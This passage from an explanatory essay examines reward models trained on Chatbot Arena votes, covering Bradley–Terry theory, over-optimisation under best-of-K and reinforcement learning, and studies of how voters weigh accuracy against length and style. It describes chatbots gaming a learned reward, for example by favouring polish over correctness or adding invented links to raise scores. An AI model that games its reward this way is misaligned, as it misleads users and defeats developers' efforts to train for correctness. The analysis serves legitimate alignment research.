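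The winning model was a classifier. According to its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, it reads the question and both answers as one text, cut off at 2,000 tokens, and converts its three outputs into probabilities. It can therefore compare the answers directly and needs no formula for ties.

The sample question on that page asks for the height of a window blind. One reply refers the customer to the product sheet, and the other gives the height as 130 cm. The classifier can estimate which reply a voter would prefer, but it can't check the measurement because the true height isn't in its input.

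*Chatbot Arena Human Preference Predictions*, by Golubev, who finished 33rd in the competition, describes the winner's method. The winner split the training data into five parts, or folds, and used them to train two large models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2-72B, which have about 70 billion parameters each. For each fold, the winner then trained a smaller model, Gemma2-9B, to reproduce the large models' probabilities, a method known as distillation. The winner averaged the small sets of added weights from the five Gemma2-9B copies to produce a single 9-billion-parameter model. The whole process ran on eight high-end graphics processors.

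Distillation suits noisy votes because the small model can learn from a large model's predictions when a comparison was debatable. A single vote records only that A won, whereas a prediction might be 60% for A, 15% for B and 25% for a tie.

Kaggle scored entries by the same logarithmic loss as in the worked example, extended to three outcomes and averaged over the hidden battles. An entry that gives each outcome a probability of one third scores −ln(1/3), or 1.10. CLIST, a site that tracks contest results, lists the 79th-place competitor with a loss of 0.99, so the winning loss was no higher than that. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to giving the actual outcome a probability of about 37%, compared with 33% for equal guesses.

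The unpredictability of votes limits how well any forecaster can do. If the true odds of a battle were 50% for A, 20% for B and 30% for a tie, a forecaster who knew them exactly would still average a log loss of 1.03. Ecosyste.ms' *4th Place Solution for the Kaggle Competition* (2024) describes an entry that evidently allowed for odd votes even in clear cases. When one answer was empty, it gave the other an 88% chance of winning, and when the two answers were identical, it gave a tie an 88% chance. The entry also ran each battle twice with the answers swapped and averaged the results, because the order of the answers can affect the predictions of a classifier that reads both.

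A three-way classifier is awkward as a training signal because it doesn't score answers individually. Picking the best of sixteen answers may take up to 120 comparisons, whereas an ordinary reward model needs sixteen scores. The classifier's predictions can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which can't happen when each answer has a single score.

### Written judgements and labels from language models

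Some newer reward models, called generative reward models, write an analysis of the answers before choosing between them. NVIDIA's version for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) takes a conversation and two candidate answers, writes out the strengths and weaknesses of each, scores each for helpfulness and then ranks them.

NVIDIA trained the judge described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* with reinforcement learning instead of the Bradley–Terry loss. It started from Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba that already reasons in writing. The model wrote eight judgements on each training example, and training made the ones that earned a higher reward more likely. NVIDIA built on the HelpSteer3 method, in which the judge has to predict the annotators' scores and preferences. The training data combined the HelpSteer3 dataset, the subset of Arena's 140k votes and artificial examples about safety.

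A judge that writes before it decides can redo the ticket sum, but whether it learns to do so depends on the labels. If voters preferred the answer that gave £75, the judge gets no reward for working out £80 and picking the correct answer, but it does get rewarded for praising the clear layout of the £75 answer and picking that one.

Sources disagree on whether these judges are better than Bradley–Terry models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites several earlier works as showing that they work better on unfamiliar answers and are harder to exploit during training. Lambert's textbook says they tend to score lower than ordinary reward models on tests. NVIDIA reports that its judge improved steadily on two public tests during training, which is good evidence that the training worked but doesn't show whether the judge is better than a Bradley–Terry model.

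Language models can also supply the labels. The simplest method is to prompt one to compare two answers and treat its choice as a vote. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), NVIDIA trained a reward model on 10,000 human-annotated examples and then used it to rank new answers from several chatbots, which produced far more pairs than the annotators had. In earlier rounds, an LLM judge ranked the answers.

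*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) instead uses a language model to filter existing labels. The model writes a structured evaluation of each pair, and the pair stays in the training data only if the model's preference agrees with the existing label. Applied to arena votes, this would remove many careless clicks. It would also remove votes where a knowledgeable voter spotted an error that the model missed, and those may be the most valuable votes.

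One source in that study, Code-Preference-Pairs, doesn't rely on opinion. It consists of working programs, each paired with a version that had bugs added on purpose. Giveaways such as comments that mention the error are deleted, so a reward model can't pick out the correct program by its style.

### Which reward models learned from arena votes

Most well-known reward models were not trained on arena votes, though researchers often compare reward models with them.

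| Reward model | Source of its labels | Arena votes? |
|---|---|---|
| Starling (2023) | GPT-4's rankings of answers, from a collection called Nectar | no |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward (2024) | 10,000 examples rated by human annotators (HelpSteer2) | no |
| Skywork-Reward (2024) | about 80,000 pairs from existing collections, filtered by rules and human checks | no |
| Athene (2024) | unclear | unclear |
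| Kaggle winner (2024) | the 55k release | yes |
| Nemotron 3 Nano's judge (2025) | HelpSteer3, part of the 140k release, artificial safety data | in part |
| Arena's own (2026) | more than five million human preferences | presumably all |

Starling was trained on labels from a language model, not on arena votes, though it is easy to assume otherwise because Starling and the arena both came from Berkeley. Its loss extends the Bradley–Terry formula from pairs to whole rankings. The model predicts which answer comes first, then which comes first among the rest, and so on. Athene, from the company Nexusflow, shares two authors with *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, but that doesn't show that they used the same data.

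Arena prompts can also be mistaken for vote data. NVIDIA included prompts collected by LMSYS when it generated artificial preference data for Nemotron-4. Those prompts show what arena users asked, but not which answers they liked.

Neither Skywork-Reward nor Starling was trained on arena votes, so a low score for either model on a test of correctness is weak evidence about those votes. The most direct evidence would come from Arena's own reward model, which has 32 billion parameters and uses an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, but Arena has kept it private.

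## What theory says a reward fitted to votes can recover

The Bradley–Terry loss is simple enough to analyse mathematically without access to any particular reward model. This analysis shows the most a reward model could learn from votes, given unlimited data and perfect training.

### What the fit pins down

Suppose two replies to the train ticket question are both wrong, one giving £75 and the other £45, which is what someone gets by taking another 25% off the £60. If 70% of voters prefer the £75 reply, the fitted scores will differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Because the votes determine only this difference, they can rank the two replies but can't show that either is wrong.

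A real network's scores settle at some level for each prompt because the same weights score every prompt, but the votes don't determine that level. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had to recentre every reward model they compared so that the starting chatbot's answers had an average score of zero.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) argues that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, a property it calls order consistency, and that the Bradley–Terry model has this property. Order consistency is enough for many purposes, including best-of-K selection, which keeps the top answer whatever its score. But the "right" order here is set by whatever drives the votes, which may not be correctness.

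### One number for each answer

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every answer has a single score, that all comparisons are equally noisy and that voters are interchangeable. Arena votes break all of these assumptions to some degree.

Single scores can't represent preferences that form a cycle. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) reports such a cycle in Arena's votes on image-related prompts. Gemini 2.0 Flash won most of its battles with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which won most of its battles with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which won most of its battles with Gemini 2.0 Flash. A plausible reason, given by Lambert, is that a reward model combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste into one number, while people's preferences shift with context and framing.

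Circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, seem to do little practical damage. Bakshi and colleagues found that models allowing for them predicted unseen Arena votes hardly any better than plain scores did. That evidence concerns chatbots' overall scores, though, and circular preferences could be more common among individual answers.

### Voters who want different things

Differences between voters are a bigger problem. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a vote but isn't in the reward model's input, including who the voter is, what they wanted from the answer and whether they checked its arithmetic.

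With hidden context, a Bradley–Terry fit provably ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average share of votes it would win in head-to-head comparisons with each of the other answers. The fitted reward therefore combines the preferences of a mixed population, much as an election does.

Suppose 55 of every 100 voters go by appearance and 45 redo the sum. Between the polished £75 reply and the plain £80 reply, the polished one wins 55% of the votes and gets the higher score. Then a third reply joins the comparison, a scruffy one that gives £45. Voters who go by appearance put it last, while those who redo the sum put £80 first and split evenly between the two wrong answers. The £75 reply wins 55% of votes against £80 and 77.5% against £45, an average of 66%. The £80 reply wins 45% against £75 and 100% against £45, an average of 72.5%. The fitted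 reward now ranks the correct answer first, even though most voters still prefer the £75 reply to the £80 one.

A reward model's scores for two answers can therefore depend on which other answers people compared them with. The theorem assumes unlimited votes spread evenly over all pairs, and scores that can take any value. Arena has about one vote per pair of answers, so a real reward model has to estimate the missing comparisons from similar prompts and will match the Borda count only roughly.

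Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that the fitted reward ranks answers by their average benefit to voters if voters' departures from the average opinion are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Careless clicks roughly meet this condition, but voters' factual mistakes don't, because a polished error fools more people than a poorly presented one.

They proved that without such a condition, no method can reliably recover average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. A vote records which answer someone preferred but not how much was at stake. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. For the poorer minority, the information may decide whether they can afford to go.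 Training on votes teaches the chatbot to leave it out. Similarly, someone about to act on an answer about a drug dose gets the same single vote as someone idly testing the site.

The average benefit that voters perceive also differs from correctness, because a voter who doesn't notice a wrong dose in an answer counts that answer as good.

Siththaranjan and colleagues used a preference dataset from Anthropic to test the effect of mixed labels. Half of the labels record which answer was more helpful, and the other half record which was more harmless. They gave the reward models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. The model trained only on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer 52.4% of the time, the one trained only on harmlessness labels 3.7%, and the one trained on both 25.1%. A version of the combined model that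 predicted a range of scores for each answer, and ranked answers by the low end of the range, preferred the harmful answer 13.4% of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary combined model.

Arena votes mix questions of correctness and taste in much the same way, with no label to separate them.

### Near-copies and the common scale

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the odds that one chatbot beats another depend only on the gap between their scores. Bakshi and colleagues tested this on the 1.8 million votes in Arena's battle log and found that votes between related chatbots are more lopsided than the formula predicts.

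| Relation between the two chatbots | How decisive votes are, relative to unrelated chatbots | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 times | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 times | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 times | 1.01 to 1.19 |

These figures multiply the gap in score, so the effect on win rates is modest. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, compared with the 60.3% predicted from their results against other chatbots.

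The 140k release gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. All three are in the same direction, but the release is too small to establish each one separately. Bakshi and colleagues dropped ties for their main result, and including them lowers the figure for versions to 1.21.

A likely explanation is that related chatbots share quirks, which cancel out when a voter compares their answers, so the vote depends on the few details that differ. Consistent with this, votes were more decisive between chatbots that word their answers alike, and similarity of wording predicted decisiveness better than similarity of meaning.

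During training, a reward model has to compare two answers from the same chatbot to the same prompt, and these are closer still. Bakshi and colleagues hypothesize that the pattern may extend to reward models. An Arena score averages over many prompts, so the cause may not carry over to scores for single answers. The researchers also found a multiplier of 1.17 in human choices between summaries written by the same model, but the effect did not hold up in the training portion of that data alone.

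If the hypothesis is right, best-of-K selection should work almost as well, because widening the gap between two answers doesn't change which one ranks higher. The distortion would affect DPO and reinforcement learning more, since both use the size of the gap as well as its direction.

### When the correct answer wins

Suppose now that the fit has worked and the reward model reproduces what voters like. A simple version of the reward is

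reward = a × (perceived correctness) + b × (style),

where a and b are the weights that voters in effect give to the two qualities. Whether this reward picks out correct answers depends on the weights and also on how many answers compete.

In an invented example, being correct is worth 1.0 and each standard deviation of style is worth 0.6. A chatbot writes K answers to a hard question. One is correct and has average style, and the other K − 1 are wrong, with style drawn at random from a normal distribution. A wrong answer beats the correct one only if its style is at least 1.67 standard deviations above average. About 5% of wrong answers meet that threshold, so the correct answer wins a single comparison about 95% of the time.

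Best-of-K selection sets the correct answer against the best-styled of all the wrong ones.

| K | Expected style bonus of the best wrong answer | Lead of the correct answer | Chance that selection picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 86% |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 71% |
| 16 | 1.04 | −0.04 | 48% |
| 32 | 1.23 | −0.23 | 22% |

With about 16 answers, the highest-scoring wrong answer overtakes the right one. The reward model is the same in every row and would still score 95% on a test of single pairs.

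*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in general terms. When the highest-scoring of K = 64 answers is selected, about half of the selected answers come from the top 1% of scores, which barely affects an average over ordinary pairs. One of the paper's simulated reward models had a ranking accuracy of 0.828 and still selected worse answers as K grew.

The crossover point is very sensitive to the weight on correctness. If voters notice fewer errors and the weight falls from 1.0 to 0.5, the best wrong answer overtakes at about K = 4. If the weight rises to 1.5, this doesn't happen until about K = 100.

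The example is harsh in assuming that only one answer is correct, however many the chatbot writes. Suppose instead that a quarter of the chatbot's answers are correct and that style varies as much among these as among the wrong ones. Increasing K then also adds well-written correct answers. With the original weights, selection by the preference reward improves with every increase in K, picking a correct answer 56% of the time at K = 4, 84% at K = 16 and 91% at K = 32. A program that could check the answers would find a correct one 68% of the time at K = 4 and 99% at K = 16.

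Selecting responses with higher reward therefore does not necessarily lower quality, even if voters have a taste for style. Gao and colleagues showed that if the reward equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, expected quality always rises with the reward. Some of the selection is wasted on noise, in proportion to the noise's variance.

### How selection makes answers worse

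Over-optimisation, where true quality falls as the reward rises, requires a further cause. One possibility is that wrong answers vary more in score than correct ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, model selection as a comparison between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. As the number of answers grows, the advantage tends to shift from the group with the higher average score to the group with the wider spread, because a wider spread produces more extreme scores.

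If correct answers have average score μ_c and spread σ_c, and wrong answers have a lower average μ_w and a wider spread σ_w, the wrong side catches up at roughly

K* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

If correct answers have a lead of 1.0 and a spread of 0.6, and wrong answers have a spread of 1.0, K* is about 23. If the wrong answers' spread is 0.8 instead, K* is about 270,000, more than anyone would sample in practice. The formula is only an approximation, but it shows that over-optimisation could be a practical concern for one reward model and not for another that looks similar.

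Wrong answers could easily vary more in score than right answers, since there are many more ways to be wrong. Some wrong answers are obvious nonsense and score very low, while others are fluent and confident and score very high.

Rare, very large scoring errors can also cause over-optimisation. Normally distributed errors are almost never extreme, but "heavy-tailed" ones sometimes are, and a large enough search will find them. Gui and colleagues proved that when errors are independent of quality, the selected answer keeps improving as the search grows if the errors are normal, but eventually becomes no better than one picked at random if they are heavy-tailed. For some distributions in between, quality levels off. In their tests with real answers and reward models, quality rarely started to fall as the search grew, and did so only in code generation.

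Heavy-tailed reward errors also defeat the usual safeguard in reinforcement learning, the penalty for drifting from the original chatbot. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a chatbot can then earn an arbitrarily high reward by producing a few answers with enormous scores, while barely drifting and becoming no more useful. They examined two public reward models, including Starling, and found that the scores looked mostly normally distributed, which is reassuring because normal distributions have light tails. But their proof that usefulness keeps growing under light-tailed errors also requires those errors to be independent of quality, an assumption they write "seems to be violated in practice".

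The third route is that training leads the chatbot to produce answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model learns to favour length and keeps rewarding it well past the point where extra words help.

Reinforcement learning makes this more likely than best-of-K selection does, because it changes how the chatbot writes. With the weights above, improving an answer's style by 1.67 standard deviations raises the reward as much as correcting the answer, and a chatbot can usually learn to add headings more easily than it can learn arithmetic. If the new style doesn't affect correctness, the reward rises while correctness stops improving. Correctness falls if the new style makes mistakes more likely, for instance because longer answers have more room for them or because the chatbot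 stops admitting when it is unsure.

### The first measurements

Researchers had often noticed over-optimisation before 2022, but Gao and colleagues at OpenAI were the first to measure it carefully. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised chatbots against those models.

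The true score first rose and then fell, while the small models' scores kept rising. Gao and colleagues described the curves with two formulas,

best-of-K: R = d(α − βd), reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d),

where R is the gain in true score and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the chatbot's answers have moved from where they started. The α term captures the early gains and the β term the damage that later overtakes them. For best-of-K selection, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β).

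The best-of-K formula, fitted to results for K up to 1,000, correctly predicted the curve up to K = 60,000. The KL divergence from the original model is only 1.8 at K = 16, compared with about 10 at K = 60,000, so the sixteen or so answers that a developer might sample in practice apply fairly weak optimization pressure.

In their reinforcement learning runs, penalizing the chatbot for drifting from its starting point worked much like stopping training early. The penalty did not raise the true score the chatbot could reach at a given distance from that starting point, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

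Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the training data, since normally distributed, independent noise can't produce one. People also sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want, which matters a great deal for arena votes. The experiment leaves this problem out because the stand-in's labels were correct by definition, and Gao and colleagues name that as the main limitation of their work. A reward model trained on arena votes can misjudge what voters would choose, but it can also go wrong by correctly predicting their mistakes.

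### The case for more votes

There is a good argument that scale will solve much of this. Suppose one voter in five notices a certain kind of error and the other four vote on style. If style is unrelated to correctness, those four vote for the correct answer as often as the wrong one. Over many battles their votes cancel out, leaving the fifth voter's preference for a reward model to learn. A larger model, which starts with more factual knowledge, can then detect the same kind of error in new answers. The argument holds as long as some voters are careful and the rest aren't consistently fooled in one direction.

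Gao and colleagues' results support part of this. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance, and beyond that more data always helped. Larger reward models reached higher true scores and had a smaller β, so the true score fell less under heavy optimisation.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much more data helps. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

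√min(ln M, D),

where M is the number of comparisons and D is the KL divergence that the developer allows. More comparisons therefore make it safe to optimise harder, but the returns diminish quickly. They tested this with 1,000 prompts from Arena's 140k release, up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and best-of-K selection with K as high as 8,192. The peak true score followed the square root of ln M closely. The trend survived when they added random noise that flipped about a third of the labels.

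If the gain were exactly proportional to √ln M, increasing M from 300,000 comparisons to the 9.2 million votes on Arena's text leaderboard would raise the gain by only about 13%.

The labels in that experiment were flipped at random, with close calls the most likely to flip, so the errors favoured neither polished nor plain answers. Voters' factual mistakes probably aren't so evenly spread. If polish makes an error harder to spot, careless votes will favour polished answers instead of cancelling out. More votes give a better estimate of the weights a and b, but increasing a would take voters who catch more mistakes.

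## What statistical studies of votes show that voters reward

The previous section used invented weights for correctness and style, but researchers can estimate real ones from Arena's published votes. They measure features of the two answers in each battle, such as length and accuracy, and calculate how much each feature shifts the vote. A reward model that copied the voters perfectly would favour the same features to the same degree.

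### Right and wrong answers in mathematics

Votes are simplest to check in mathematics, because an answer is either right or wrong. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, found 2,773 prompts in the 140k release that had a single verifiable answer. They had two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, mark both replies to each prompt, and kept the 2,143 battles on which the models agreed.

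In 23% of these battles, one reply was right and the other wrong, and voters chose the right one 74% of the time. The other 26% may include some ties, in which case the right reply won more than 74% of the decisive votes. Voters made mistakes on complex formulas and on calculations that need precision, such as discounts, taxes and square roots, so the mistake in the train ticket example is realistic.

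Both replies were right in another 67% of the battles, and voters still picked a winner in 56% of those. These shares imply about 800 decisive votes between two correct answers, compared with about 365 for a correct answer over a wrong one. Even on problems with a definite answer, a reward model trained on decisive votes would therefore learn from more than twice as many choices about presentation as votes that correctly rejected a wrong answer. No single style explains the choices about presentation, since Jung and colleagues labelled about half of the winning replies concise and about half elaborate.

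Some votes contain even less information. In more than a thousand battles, the prompt was only a greeting such as "hi there", and voters picked a winner in 79% of them.

### A choice model of 128,317 battles

Most arena prompts are not mathematics problems, and most answers are neither wholly right nor wholly wrong. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, studied the full range of prompts. They pooled the 100k and 140k releases and kept the 128,317 English battles with complete data, which involved 105 chatbots.

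An LLM judge, GLM 5.2, scored every answer for accuracy from 0 to 10, with instructions to ignore style, length, tone and helpfulness. A 10 means every checkable claim is correct and any code would run, a 6 or 7 allows a minor error or an unsupported claim, and a 0 or 1 means the answer is fundamentally wrong or made up. One answer that scored 5 gave the right dates for China's college entrance exam in 2023 and 2024 but the wrong rule for when the exam usually takes place.

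Fradkin and colleagues also recorded thirteen features of style, including length, lists, headers, tables, emoji, links, tone and hedging. Their choice model then gives each answer a value to the voter:

V = (the voter's tastes × the style features) + chatbot effect − w × L(s).

Here, s is the accuracy score, L(s) is the value an answer loses by scoring s instead of 10, and w is the weight this voter puts on accuracy, which averages 1. The chatbot effect covers anything else that makes people like one chatbot's answers. The voter usually picks the answer with the higher V, and the function σ from the Bradley–Terry model converts the gap between the two values into a probability. "Both bad" is a third option with its own value, and a tie counts as half a vote for each answer.

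Fradkin and colleagues estimated the effect of each one-point drop in accuracy separately, from 10 down to 0, so some points can matter more than others. They required only that a lower score never help an answer. They also included a term for the side of the screen on which an answer appeared, which made almost no difference.

### Large errors, small errors and length

The losses below are the study's estimates, and the win rates follow from them. They apply to a voter with average tastes who compares two answers that are otherwise alike and does not reject both.

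| Accuracy score of the other answer | Loss L(s) | How often an answer scoring 10 wins |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.13 | 53% |
| 7 | 0.29 | 57% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 4 | 0.76 | 68% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 79% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 87% |
| 1 | 2.9 | 95% |

Voters penalize serious errors heavily but small ones only slightly. A perfect answer wins 57% of votes against an answer scoring 7, while an answer scoring 7 wins 73% against one scoring 3.

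When accuracy and everything else are equal, an answer one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time. One standard deviation probably means roughly three times as many tokens, since the shortest tenth of the answers had 81 tokens or fewer and the longest tenth had 1,700 or more.

The coefficients from Fradkin and colleagues can be used to weigh length against accuracy, a comparison they do not make directly. Suppose answer A scores 10 for accuracy, while answer B scores 7 and is one standard deviation longer. B gains 0.39 for its length and loses 0.29 for its inaccuracy. Its net lead of 0.10 gives it a predicted chance of winning of σ(0.10), or about 52%, despite being less accurate.

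The margin grows on prompts whose winning answers tend to be long and heavily formatted. For a prompt one standard deviation further in that direction, the penalty for inaccuracy falls to 58% of its usual level and the coefficient on length rises to 0.55. The same calculation then gives B about 59% of the votes.

Fradkin and colleagues conclude that voters value accuracy most, and their figures support this. An answer that scores 3 for accuracy loses 1.3, and offsetting that would take more than three standard deviations of extra length. Length has the largest average effect of any style feature, while a table adds 0.16 and emoji add 0.10. A fairer comparison with length uses a three-point change in accuracy, which is one standard deviation of the accuracy scores. A drop from 7 to 4 subtracts 0.47, more than one standard deviation of extra length adds, although a drop from 10 to 7 subtracts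 less.

The effect on a reward model depends on where its comparisons fall on this scale. The judge gave 40% of the answers a 10 and 69% at least a 7. In a separate set of answers from ten of the stronger chatbots, 82% scored at least a 7. As chatbots improve, more comparisons between their answers involve small errors, which lose an answer few votes.

The invented example in the previous section made correctness worth 1.67 standard deviations of style. If length stands in for style, the difference between a 10 and a 3 is worth an estimated 3.3 standard deviations of length, and the difference between a 10 and a 7 is worth 0.74. In that example, best-of-K selection begins to favour the wrong answer at about K = 4 when the ratio is near 0.74, but remains reliable well beyond K = 100 when it is 3.3. The comparison is rough. Several answers from one chatbot to the same prompt vary less in length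 than answers from 105 chatbots to all kinds of prompts, so length would have less influence in practice than these ratios imply.

Answers from the same chatbot vary in appeal. Fradkin and colleagues had nine chatbots answer 497 prompts five times each. For the same chatbot and prompt, an answer's value to the average voter had a standard deviation of 0.56, about twice the loss from scoring 7 instead of 10. That spread reflects both style and accuracy, but it shows that a reward model has plenty to select on even when one chatbot writes all the answers.

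Fradkin and colleagues also told Gemini 2.5 Pro about the style preferences of simulated users, and the choice model predicted that each user would prefer the tailored answer 68% of the time. Links accounted for 42% of the gain, more than any other feature. But the choice model scores working and broken links the same, and some of the added links may not have worked. A chatbot trained with this model as its reward could score higher by inventing sources.

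### Voters who put no weight on accuracy

Voters vary widely around these averages. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of users put no weight on judged accuracy, while a user at the 75th percentile gives it 1.6 times the average weight.

The 16% depends partly on an assumption that nobody prefers inaccurate answers. When the researchers dropped it, a model in which 10% of users mildly prefer the less accurate answer fitted equally well. A model with three groups of voters fitted better than either. In that model, 35% of users give accuracy almost no weight, 48% give it about a fifth of the average weight, and 17% give it 5.3 times the average weight. The smallest group therefore accounts for about 90% of the total weight on accuracy (0.17 × 5.3 = 0.90).

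This is close to the hopeful case described earlier, in which one voter in five notices an error and the others' votes cancel out. Votes on length don't cancel out, however, because only 9% of users prefer shorter answers. Users are more evenly split on emoji and tables, as 46% dislike emoji and 42% prefer an answer without a table. A reward model trained on everyone's votes would learn a clear preference for length and only weak ones for emoji and tables.

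The estimates also can't distinguish voters who don't care about an error from voters who don't notice it. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), a study of human raters outside the arena, raters judged answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Rating accuracy separately from other qualities made language models' evaluations much better, especially on facts, but did not significantly improve crowd workers' evaluations. If the crowd workers had noticed the errors but given them little weight, a separate accuracy rating should have helped, so they probably missed many of them.

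### How far to trust the estimates

The accuracy scores come from a language model, which makes mistakes. Fradkin and colleagues had a second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, score the answers in 1,400 battles. When they grouped the scores into low (0–3), middle (4–6) and high (7–10), the two judges agreed on 81% of answers. But of the answers the first judge rated in the middle group, the second judge put only 46% there.

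Random mistakes by the judge would make voters seem to care less about accuracy than they do, because some battles between a "10" and a "7" would really be between equally accurate answers. A bias that the judge shares with voters would make them seem to care more than they do. If both mistake a confident false claim for a true one, a vote for that answer counts as a vote for accuracy. Disagreement between the two judges wasn't significantly related to length, tables or emoji, which is some reassurance, but both are language models and may make the same mistakes.

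A simple win rate doesn't depend on the choice model, though it still relies on the judge's accuracy scores. When two answers had different scores, the higher-scoring one won 58% of the time, counting ties as half a win. When the scores fell in different groups, it won 64% of the time. Both rates are lower than the 74% that Jung and colleagues found in mathematics, where one answer was plainly wrong and many voters could check it.

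The votes are also a selected sample, since users can leave without voting. If people who can't tell which answer is right tend to leave, the remaining votes overstate how well users spot errors. If people vote mainly when an answer suits their taste, the estimates may exaggerate the influence of style. Fradkin and colleagues assume that tastes are the same across all combinations of chatbots and answers that received votes, and acknowledge that Arena's users may differ from other people.

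These studies also treat almost all battles as separate events, so they cannot distinguish one voter who sometimes checks facts and sometimes votes carelessly from two voters with different habits.

### How style control works

Arena uses a simpler version of the same idea to adjust its leaderboard. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the method, called style control, after users asked why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low.

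The calculation starts by counting the tokens, headers, bold passages and lists in both answers. For each feature, it divides the difference between the two counts by their sum, so that what matters is the relative difference. An answer of 520 tokens differs from one of 500 by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. After putting the features on a common scale, LMSYS adds them to the Bradley–Terry formula:

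P(A beats B) = σ(score of A − score of B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

Each z is the difference in one feature, and each γ is the effect of that feature on votes. The fit estimates the γs and the chatbots' scores together. A chatbot's score then reflects how it would do against an opponent whose answers had the same length and formatting.

LMSYS published these coefficients in August 2024.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
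|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length matters far more than formatting. The table also shows how hard it is to separate features that occur together. The coefficient for lists drops from 0.111 to 0.031 when length is added to the fit. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the fit without length attributed some of the effect of length to lists.

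With style control, GPT-4o-mini fell in the rankings from sixth to eleventh and xAI's Grok-2-mini from sixth to eighteenth, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth and Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth to tenth.

The leaderboard has shown the style-controlled ranking by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which uses the same method to estimate style effects in its own votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) applies the method to the French arena compar:IA, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes an arena that adjusts for loading time as well as style. But in August 2025 Arena went back to the plain Bradley–Terry model for its search leaderboard, because style had different effects there.

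Style control can overcorrect. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer longer and may also make it better. Style control can't separate the effect of length from the effect of reasoning, so a chatbot that reasons well may lose credit for it. Fradkin and colleagues partly avoid this problem by including accuracy in their model, and they still find a large effect of length. But some of the extra length may be useful, since someone who asks for holiday ideas may reasonably prefer ten accurate suggestions to three.

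Style control can also correct too little. It adjusts only for the features it counts, so it doesn't help when a confident wrong answer beats a cautious right one of the same length and layout. If no voter notices an error, it doesn't affect the votes, so reweighting them can't reveal it. Style control also adjusts the chatbots' scores, not the votes, so a reward model trained on the raw votes still learns to favour length.

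### Tone, caution and flattery

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji and tone to the features in style control. A language model sorted the chatbots' replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users jokingly ask chatbots to insult them.

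These win rates don't account for other differences between the answers, and the cheerful chatbots may also have been stronger or wordier. A cheerful tone by itself wins few votes. When Chen, Chiang and colleagues controlled for formatting, length and the chatbots' strength, the coefficients for tone ranged from −0.043 for negative to 0.029 for very positive, with neutral at −0.026, compared with 0.238 for length. Fradkin and colleagues, who also held accuracy constant, found that a positive tone raised an answer's chance of winning by about one percentage point.

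Tentative hedging slightly lowers an answer's chance of winning. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that a hedged answer wins between 47% and 48% of the time against an equally accurate answer without hedging. This works against a chatbot that admits uncertainty when it has good reason to. In battles over disputed political and historical topics, Jung and colleagues found that answers that took a side won 54% of the time against balanced ones, but with only 81 such battles, the difference could easily be due to chance.

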